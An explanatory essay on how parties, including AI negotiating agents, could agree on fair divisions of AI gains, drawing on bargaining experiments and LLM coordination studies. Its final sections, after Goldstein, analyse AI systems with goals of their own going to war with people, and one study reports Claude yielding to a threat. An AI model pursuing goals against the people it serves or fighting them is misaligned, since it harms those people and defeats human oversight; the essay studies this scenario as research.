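A government that knows which rule would give it the largest gains, whether a kind of equality or a measure of existing shares, may also come to believe that this rule is the fair one. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, call this a self-serving bias and attribute it to how selectively people weigh information.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 experiment by Messick and Sentis in which participants said how much one person should be paid for ten hours of work if another had earned $25 for seven. Two familiar rules give different answers, $25 for equal pay and $35.71 for pay in proportion to hours. Participants who had supposedly worked the ten hours thought $35.24 was fair, which is almost exactly proportional. Those who had supposedly worked the seven hours suggested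 $30.29, about halfway between the two amounts.

Babcock and colleagues paired 98 business students and gave each pair a lawsuit to settle, in which one student was suing the other for $100,000 over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the $30,560 that a judge had already awarded. The students didn't know this figure, but they guessed it before bargaining and were rewarded if they came close.

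Although they were rewarded for accuracy, the plaintiffs' guesses about the judge's decision exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 9 of 26 pairs (35 per cent) failed to settle. In other pairs, each side first had to list the weaknesses in its own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, they spent half as much on legal fees, and 1 of 23 pairs (4 per cent) failed to settle. With so few pairs, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But across both groups, the guesses differed by much more in pairs that failed to settle ($41,800) than in pairs that settled ($6,562).

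Just telling people about the bias had no effect in earlier experiments. They expected the other side to suffer from it but seemed to think they were immune. Experience may not remove it either, since Babcock and Loewenstein found the bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

I expect the list of weaknesses to help less with dividing AI gains. The students were guessing at a ruling that existed, so thinking harder about the case could bring both guesses closer to it. No judge will rule on how much of the gains belongs to China or to the public. Two governments could each examine their own case honestly and still disagree about which principle should apply.

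### Two parties or ten

Suppose each party independently follows the leading rule 95 per cent of the time, as players with two aces did. Two parties will both follow it about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and ten parties will all follow it about 60 per cent of the time. All 193 members of the United Nations would follow it about once in 20,000 attempts. If each party follows the rule only half the time, as in pairs with unequal aces, two parties will both follow it 25 per cent of the time, and ten will all do so about once in a thousand attempts.

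Real governments' choices are correlated because they read the same news, copy their allies and often negotiate in blocs. If ten countries formed three blocs, all ten would follow the rule 86 per cent of the time. A deal might also survive a few dissenters. If it needed only eight of the ten parties, its chance of success would rise from 60 to 99 per cent.

An arrangement can tolerate dissenters only if they can't spoil it for everyone else. If a country stays out of a fund for sharing AI profits, the fund loses only that country's contribution. But a country that refuses to tax those profits could attract companies from all the countries that do, so even one dissenter might undermine the arrangement.

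### Machines trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) reproduced the problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using software agents that learned by trial and error. They trained the agents separately, much as two companies might build negotiating systems without consulting each other, and then had them play together.

The simplest of their games with unequal positions has two possible agreements. One gives the first player 4 points and the second 1, while the other gives each player 2. If the players choose differently, both get nothing. Maximizing the total favors the first agreement, and helping the worse-off player favors the second. Tossing a coin between the agreements gives the players 3 and 1.5 points on average, which maximizes the product of their gains. An impartial person could defend any of the three. When positions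 are symmetric, all such criteria recommend a fair coin toss between the two players' favorite outcomes.

Stastny and colleagues used four environments. Two of them, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate, and separately trained agents usually found it. The other two were a repeated version of the game just described and a version of the coin game with unequal positions. In these two, agents did slightly worse with separately trained partners that used the same criterion and much worse with partners that used a different one. In the repeated game of 4 and 1 against 2 and 2, agents with no explicit criterion settled on different agreements in different training runs, so agents from different runs often clashed.

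In the unequal coin game, the two players must step onto a "cooperation" coin together, and one of them benefits more from it. Always taking that coin produces the largest total. Under a criterion that also penalizes inequality, the player who benefits less should sometimes be free to take a second coin alone. In the table, a score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 means the best possible result by one of the two criteria. "Flexible" agents could follow either criterion.

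| First agent's criterion | Second agent: largest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flexible | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different criteria scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which criterion. The most likely reason is that they scored 0.92 when each agent's criterion favored the other, so neither took more than its partner would allow, and 0.12 when each wanted more than the other thought fair. Stastny and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes mistook a move that served a different idea of fairness for cheating, and punished it. Governments could easily make the same mistake about a rival's tax or export rule.

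A flexible agent first checks whether its partner is just following another criterion, and if so it may switch to that one. This restored most of the lost cooperation. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up playing by the stubborn one's criterion, so every agent has some reason to be stubborn. Stastny and colleagues argue that this dilemma is general, since a strategy that cooperates well with many kinds of partner also gives those partners a chance to exploit it.

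### Refusing some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has suggested a way to be flexible without rewarding stubbornness. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. A thinks 50:50 is fair. B thinks that it should have 70 and that A should have 30. If A always gives in, B gets 70, and anyone else who deals with A will learn to ask for 70 too. If A always refuses, both get nothing, even if B was sincere. Yudkowsky's rule lies between the two:

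1. B offers A 30 units.
2. A works out what B would have got from the division A thinks fair, which is 50.
3. A accepts with a probability just under 50/70, or about 71 per cent.
4. B therefore gets slightly less than 50 on average, and would have done better by offering half.

A gets about 21 units on average, compared with nothing if it always refused. A is more likely to refuse larger demands, with a chance of 17 per cent if B demands 60 and 44 per cent if B demands 90. A doesn't have to decide whether B is greedy or honestly mistaken, because B gains nothing by exaggerating.

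The explanatory article *Ultimatum game* describes the rule for a $10 prize and acknowledges that nobody has derived it from basic principles of rational choice. It adds that the right probability of accepting depends on how other people behave. Suppose most people accept a $3 offer 70 per cent of the time, so that the proposer averages $4.90. If more than one person in 14 accepts it 90 per cent of the time instead, a proposer who can't tell them apart will average more than $5. Everyone else then has to refuse more often to keep low offers less profitable than an even split.

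People already do something similar, though they refuse low offers more often than the rule requires. They are also much more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter has ruled out any larger offer. A wish to discourage stingy proposers would explain this, but a simple dislike of unequal shares would not.

### Giving each side what the other thinks it deserves

Yudkowsky's (2013) first version of the idea, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, did not involve chance. Each side would accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also got less than it would from a fair one. For example, A could take 35 units as long as B got no more than 48. Each side would prepare a list of such bargains, each a little worse for both than the last, and they would settle where their lists met.

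Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, replied with a simpler variant in which each party receives what the other thinks it deserves. B thinks A deserves 30 and A thinks B deserves 50, so A gets 30, B gets 50, and neither gets the remaining 20.

| Response to the clash | A gets | B gets | Neither gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A gives in | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| They split the difference | 40 | 60 | 0 |
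| Yudkowsky's rule, on average | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Armstrong's variant | 30 | 50 | 20 |

Splitting the difference wastes nothing, but it rewards exaggeration. If B had claimed 90 instead of 70, the midpoint would have given it 70. Armstrong had earlier proved that any bargaining method that gives the parties no reason to misrepresent what they want must allow some waste.

Under Armstrong's variant, the loss equals the amount by which the claims exceed the total. Claims of 50 and 70 exceed a total of 100 by 20, so the parties lose 20. If A also became biased and claimed 70, each would get 30 and they would lose 40. Anything that reduced the bias, such as the list of weaknesses in the lawsuit experiment, would save them as many units as it took off their excess claims.

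Commenters on Yudkowsky's post found a weakness in the variant. B gets 50 whether it claims 50 or 70, so its claim affects only A. A spiteful B could claim 100 and leave A with nothing without losing anything itself, or threaten to do so unless A paid. The remedy is a small penalty. In an example from *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes the idea for any number of players, each player takes a tenth of a unit off the other's share for every unit that it falls short of its own fair share. At that rate, A would get 27.8 units and B 47.8. B would now lose about two units by insisting on 70, and the total loss would rise from 20 to 24.

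A rule of this kind could also keep one dissenter from leaving a large group with nothing. Suppose ten parties are dividing 100 units. Nine favor 10 units each, and the tenth wants 20 for itself and an equal split of the rest. In the ordinary demand game, the tenth party's claim leaves everyone with nothing. If each party instead receives the least that any other thinks it deserves, the dissenter gets 10 units, the others get about 8.9 each, and the group loses 10 of the 100 units.

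The rule requires only that neither party benefits from the units they forgo, so the parties don't have to destroy them. Two governments dividing AI gains, for example, could give the disputed part to poorer countries. Those countries would then have an interest in prolonging the dispute, but that problem seems tolerable.

### Using the rules between great powers

Yudkowsky's rule leaves a 29 per cent chance of breakdown in the example. That risk may be acceptable when the prize is $10, but not when breakdown could mean a trade war or an uncontrolled AI race.

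The worse a breakdown would be for B, the smaller the chance of breakdown A needs to make insisting unprofitable. In Forethought's example of a race with one winner, B's utility is 2 from the race, 3.70 from half the total and 3.85 from 70 per cent. A can therefore accept 30 per cent of the total with a probability just under 1.70/1.85, or about 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of a race. If breakdown instead left each side with a single unit, a 4 per cent chance would be enough, though that is still a large risk if the breakdown is a war.

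A also has to carry out the refusal, even though accepting 30 units would be better for A than getting nothing, and B may count on A accepting. Few leaders could explain to voters that they had rejected a treaty because of a random number.

If the gains come in many separate parts, A could avoid the gamble by accepting B's terms on about 71 per cent of the parts and declining the rest. Each side would then get for certain what the gamble would have given it on average. For example, a country might open some of its markets to a rival's AI products on the rival's terms and keep others closed.

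Both rules also require each party to know how the other will respond. If B expects A to give in, A's willingness to refuse deters nothing and the parties suffer the breakdowns. A must also be able to see what B has taken. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022), a responder sees a claimant's claim imperfectly, and the less clearly the responder sees it, the greater the risk of conflict. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the same evidence of what the claimant took, but may be unable to when the evidence is private. AI profits are similarly hard to observe because companies can book them in different countries. Published accounts that both governments trusted would help more than private intelligence estimates.

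Yudkowsky stressed that refusing part of a bargain doesn't penalize the other side if it can make up the difference elsewhere. An AI company loses little when one government rejects its terms if it can build its next data center in a neighboring country. Two great powers have fewer alternatives to each other, so the rules may suit them better in this respect, even though breakdowns between them are more dangerous.

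### A fallback that needs no shared idea of fairness

Researchers have since looked for ways to limit the damage without asking the parties what is fair. The most developed proposal is by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), and Jesse Clifton also worked on the 2021 experiments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* studies computer programs that bargain for their owners and can read each other's code. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and sometimes leaves somebody better off.

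In one example, two AI assistants must choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favorite slot because it expects the other to yield. The proposed remedy adds a second stage, in which each assistant works out whether insisting would lead to a clash. If it would, and both assistants have the same fallback, they choose slot 3. Otherwise they bargain as before. An owner therefore gives up no bargaining power by adding the fallback, as long as the other side doesn't respond by bargaining harder.

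An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The general result is that, under certain conditions, each party will want a fallback that guarantees everyone at least as much as they would get from the efficient outcome they like least. If A and B could agree only on 50:50, 70:30 in B's favor, or something in between, A's worst efficient outcome would give it 30 and B's would give it 50, the same shares as in Armstrong's variant. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes the connection and adds that Yudkowsky had not proved that each party would want to take part.

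The guarantee is much weaker if the parties could agree on any division, however lopsided. Each party's worst efficient outcome is then to get nothing. The fallback would spare them a war that left both worse off than getting nothing, but it would give neither any of the gains.

The conditions are also strict. The parties must make their commitments simultaneously, be able to verify each other's commitments, and know what each outcome is worth to the others. They must also not expect others to punish them for adding a fallback. Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out that this last assumption is doubtful, because a party that knows a fallback is available may have reason to accept fewer of the other outcomes. The suggested fix is to offer the fallback only to parties that don't exploit it, but this is still tentative.

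The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, has continued this work. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems or the people overseeing them might make commitments that rule out such fallbacks. In the agenda's example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, outlines how to test AI models for behavior and reasoning that would interfere with these fallbacks.

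Governments can read each other's laws, though they can't read each other's intentions the way a program reads code. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries negotiating over the climate could pass bills whose terms depend on those of other countries' bills. A similar law on AI gains might state a country's full claim and a smaller one that would take effect only if a rival's law contained a matching clause.

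## AI systems as negotiators and as parties

Some companies already let AI systems bargain for them. Walmart uses agents built on large language models to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, 2026). Governments and companies could use similar agents to decide what to claim from AI gains. If only one side used them, its agents and the other side's people would have to find the same division obvious.

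### Do models match people?

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions and the picking, guessing and matching tasks from Bardsley's 2010 experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city's set has 14 questions, and each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in varying order.

The main results pool seven models: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. They came out between April 2024 and August 2025, so all were more than a year old by December 2026. When simply picking an option, the models agreed with each other more often than people did, because people's tastes vary. When trying to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

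Models coordinated better with models from their own family. The table shows each group's score when its models were trying to match, on the version of the coordination index where 1 means no better than chance.

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain question | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, prompt about culture | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain question | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
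| Nottingham, prompt about culture | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The prompt about culture told a model that it and its partner both came from the city in question and asked it to choose what people there would like. Two other prompts, which asked for distinctive options or listed features that make an option stand out, had little effect overall.

The Nottingham questions often depend on shared habits. People offered five times of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers, but nearly all of them chose Saturday night when given the prompt about culture. When the options were five things to win, people chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. Aharon and colleagues found that the models favored options at the center of a set, whereas people used several kinds of cue.

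More reasoning didn't help. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger GPT-oss model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, although the order was random. Models also chose for reasons a partner was unlikely to share. Given a list of years, many chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list, while people tended to choose 2000. When told it was in Nottingham, GPT-oss often chose 1978, the year the city's football club won the league.

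A high score shows only that models agree with each other. Given a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida and scored 2.88. Models prompted to choose the most distinctive option scored 2.86 by choosing Ontario, the only one outside the United States, so a person and a model would usually have failed to match. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model, the index was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone. The prompt about culture reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49.

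An equal split should be easier for people and models to agree on than any of these answers, since it requires no local knowledge. They are more likely to disagree about precedents. A model may recall the 7 per cent seabed rate as readily as the outline of the nuclear bargain, and wrongly predict that a minister will too.

### Sharing discs with a person

Aharon and colleagues also used a game with a conflict of interest, similar to the disc games in which nearness helped people coordinate. Each player assigns every disc to herself or to the other player. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise both lose 20 per cent of its value.

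The researchers combined the models' choices with choices that 93 students had made in an earlier experiment. They also tested two simple programs, one that gives each disc to the nearer player and one that claims everything. These are the total payoffs across the games:

| Player 1 and player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss and person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
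| Person and GPT-oss | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Nearest-player program and person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Greedy program and person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Greedy program and greedy program | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

Replacing a person with GPT-oss helped both sides, mainly because the model caused fewer disputes. But a selfish owner would have preferred the greedy program. It earned more than the model, while the students lost money, because many students conceded discs to the other player and each dispute cost the program only a fifth of the disc's value. If both owners chose the greedy program for this reason, both would lose.

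Telling the larger GPT-oss model to maximize its own payoff did not make it play like the greedy program. As player 1, it averaged 27.3 with that instruction and 28.5 without it. An owner who wanted a tougher negotiator would have needed a different model or more detailed instructions.

### Equal amounts and unequal needs

If two parties need different things, splitting everything equally can leave both worse off than giving each more of what it needs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test of whether agents make this mistake. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. The first values each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If they split both goods equally, each agent gets 150 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200.

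Actual AI agents sometimes ask for equal amounts when they shouldn't. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share resources such as wood and stone, which each agent needed in particular combinations for its own private projects. The agents could send up to five messages each before making their claims, and both got nothing if their combined claims to any resource exceeded the supply. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, both from 2025, and Qwen 3.5 Flash, from early 2026.

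The agents requested identical amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call these equal requests "perfunctory fairness", a shortcut that lets the agents avoid finding out what each one needs. Claude made equal requests most often (15.9 per cent of rounds) and GPT-5 mini least often (10.7 per cent).

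The 48.8 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because on average about 48 per cent of rounds across all pairings and levels of conflict fell short of the best joint result. Rounds with equal requests therefore did no worse than usual. A further test, in which the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen each other's projects, supports the explanation better. The share of rounds with both equal requests and a poor result fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent. The agents evidently relied on equality less when they could see that it reduced their joint result. But they also became more likely to repeat a poor division from an earlier round, and they reached the best joint result no more often than before.

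In the games with the most conflict, pairs of agents running the same model kept their claims within the supply in only 21.8 per cent of rounds when they couldn't talk, compared with 69.5 per cent when they could. Their shared training did not give them a reliable way to divide the resources without talking. When they could talk, Claude and GPT-5 mini did better with each other in these games than either did with a copy of itself.

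### When one side can afford to wait

Liang and Xu studied bargaining in which one side had more power. In their supply-chain experiment, a buyer agent and a seller agent took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of a deal's value each would lose with every round of delay. They tested nine models. The strongest were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, all about a year old by December 2026.

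If a buyer loses 60 per cent of the value each round and the seller loses only 10, the seller is under less pressure to agree quickly. In theory, such a buyer should get about 13 per cent of the gains from the deal, but when AI models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40.2 per cent on average. When the buyer was the patient one, it should have got about 91 per cent but got 70.9. The AI models' divisions were about three quarters of the way from the theoretical prediction to an even split in the first case, and half of the way in the second.

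Equality may not be the only reason the agents ended up nearer the middle, since agents that failed to work out how much their patience was worth would end up there too. The split also varied with the company that made the model. Buyers averaged 40 per cent when OpenAI's models bargained with copies of themselves, 50 with Google's and 70 with Alibaba's. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave the buyer 91 per cent, which is hard to explain if an even split was its focal point.

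Choosing a different company's model could therefore change a party's share. When Gemini-3-Pro bought from Qwen3-Max, it took 79 per cent of the gains, but Qwen took only 61 per cent when it was the buyer. Two governments whose agents came from different companies might have the same trouble as the separately trained agents with different fairness criteria.

An equal split may still be more focal for models than for people. Companies train different models on much of the same writing, which often treats an equal split as fair. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026), which describes an agent built for a bargaining competition, reports that the other players' results cluster at an even split. The agent's designers made it reluctant to concede more than half, and set its minimum offer lower for AI opponents (26 per cent) than for people (37 per cent).

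If AI agents negotiating for two governments shared this habit of choosing equal splits, they might quickly agree to divide a supply of chips and a supply of electricity in half. They would then miss a better deal in which the country short of chips took more chips and the other took more electricity. This risk is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that models choose equality more often than people do when an equal split conflicts with a better deal.

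### Newer models

Results for one generation of models can be a poor guide to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, in 38 games. All the models had coordination rates between 62 and 85 per cent. But in games where players can gain by betraying each other, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

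Affonso also included the Nash demand game. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the total on average, and OpenAI's newest asked for more. Two players who each demanded what Anthropic's models did on average would leave 18 to 36 of 100 units unclaimed, whereas most of the people Schelling asked claimed exactly half. These figures are rough for the strongest models, which faced only fixed programs and played each one once per game.

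Models from later in 2026 still have trouble when interests conflict. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash in games against copies of themselves. On a scale where 1 is the best joint outcome, GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven types of game, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, including the battle of the sexes. Gemini reached the best outcome in five of the seven.

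Models can also share the idea of a focal point and still choose different ones. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two agents must pass through a tunnel that fits only one at a time. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 shows the two most common solutions, "left goes first" and "right goes first". Either works if both agents use it, but if each uses a different one, they collide or wait needlessly.

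Repeated contact can solve such problems. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had groups of agents settle on a name from a list. Several models converged on the same name even when each agent saw the list in a different order, so they seem to have favored the name itself. In one group of 24, six agents who kept insisting on another name eventually got everyone to adopt it. A determined minority could similarly overturn a precedent among AI negotiators.

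*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Opus 5.5 yielded to a threat. Claude was negotiating over camping supplies for two groups, and the score was the sum of both groups' points. It proposed a division worth 39 points but accepted one worth 37 when the other side threatened to walk away. The other side would have taken the 39-point division if Claude had repeated the proposal. One case can't establish a habit, but an agent known to yield to threats would invite more of them.

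### People and AI systems on opposite sides

In all these experiments, the models pursued goals somebody had given them. AI systems with aims of their own would be parties to a division, and what they found obvious would matter even if nobody had asked them to negotiate.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems with roughly human abilities, goals that conflict with ours and enough power to fight us. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer to war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each can expect an average of 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both could accept any split from 40–60 to 60–40.

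Wars happen anyway, Goldstein argues, when the sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. A lack of focal points creates a further danger by making it harder to limit a war once it starts. He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war:

- If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4.
- If both choose total war, each gets 0.1.
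- If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

Each side does best by matching what it expects the other to do. On these figures, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too. Human enemies have gained that confidence from conspicuous limits, such as a shoreline, a national border or a ban on poison gas.

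Many of these limits work because both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. A country may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems might have no cities or civilians, and any of them might be able to fight. Their data centers could be inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people. Biological weapons wouldn't harm them. The two sides would also have no earlier wars with each other to learn from.

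Goldstein proposes ways to create some of the missing symmetry. People could keep civilian and military AI systems clearly separate, or give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, whose border both sides could recognize. They could also publish "price lists" that match each human city with a cluster of computers that an AI system would lose if it attacked that city. Goldstein takes this idea from the physicist Leo Szilard. Other proposals would make peace more valuable, for example by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and trade with people.

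Some of Goldstein's remedies are in tension. He favors AI systems that resemble people, which should give the two sides more focal points. He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs, which would make it harder for them to unite against people. The better scores within model families give this second idea some support. But different designs might also leave people facing several kinds of AI system, each treating a different limit as obvious.

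### From limits on war to shares of wealth

Goldstein's argument about focal points concerns limits on fighting, and only part of it applies to dividing gains. A side doesn't need cities or civilians of its own to accept 30 per cent of a sum. Money, computing power and energy can all be divided, and a half share means the same thing to both sides. Language models have also learned many human conventions from human writing, even though they have no shared history with humans. The Nottingham results suggest that they may need a reminder to use these conventions.

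The two sides would have more trouble deciding whom to count, because an AI system can run as many copies of itself as its computers allow. If there were as many copies as people, equal shares per head would give AI systems half of the gains. If the number of copies then tripled, they would get three quarters. Counting all people as one party and all AI systems as another would avoid this problem, but people would have little reason to accept it.

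Dividing gains according to existing shares would favor people just as strongly, since AI systems that own nothing would get nothing. Precedents are also unclear, because an AI system might resemble an employee, a company or a foreign state, and each comparison suggests a different share.

Price lists could be more useful for dividing gains than for limiting war. If AI systems mainly wanted computing power and people mainly wanted goods and services, a published rate of exchange would give both sides a common unit. But each side would argue for the rate that favored it, as Roth's players did over tickets and money. Trade would help because market prices would supply rates that neither side had chosen alone. Property rights would also give AI systems recorded holdings, which would make existing shares a possible rule for dividing gains with them.

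When the balance of power changes, the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war shifts by almost as much. If war would destroy a fifth of the total and AI systems have a 20 per cent chance of winning, then by Goldstein's formula both sides prefer peace when the AI systems get between 16 and 36 per cent. If their chance of winning later rises to 80 per cent, the range becomes 64 to 84 per cent. The two ranges do not overlap, and an equal split falls outside both.

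A more destructive war would make a lasting division easier to find. If the war destroyed 60 per cent of the total, AI systems could receive between 32 and 68 per cent both before and after the change, with an equal split at the midpoint.
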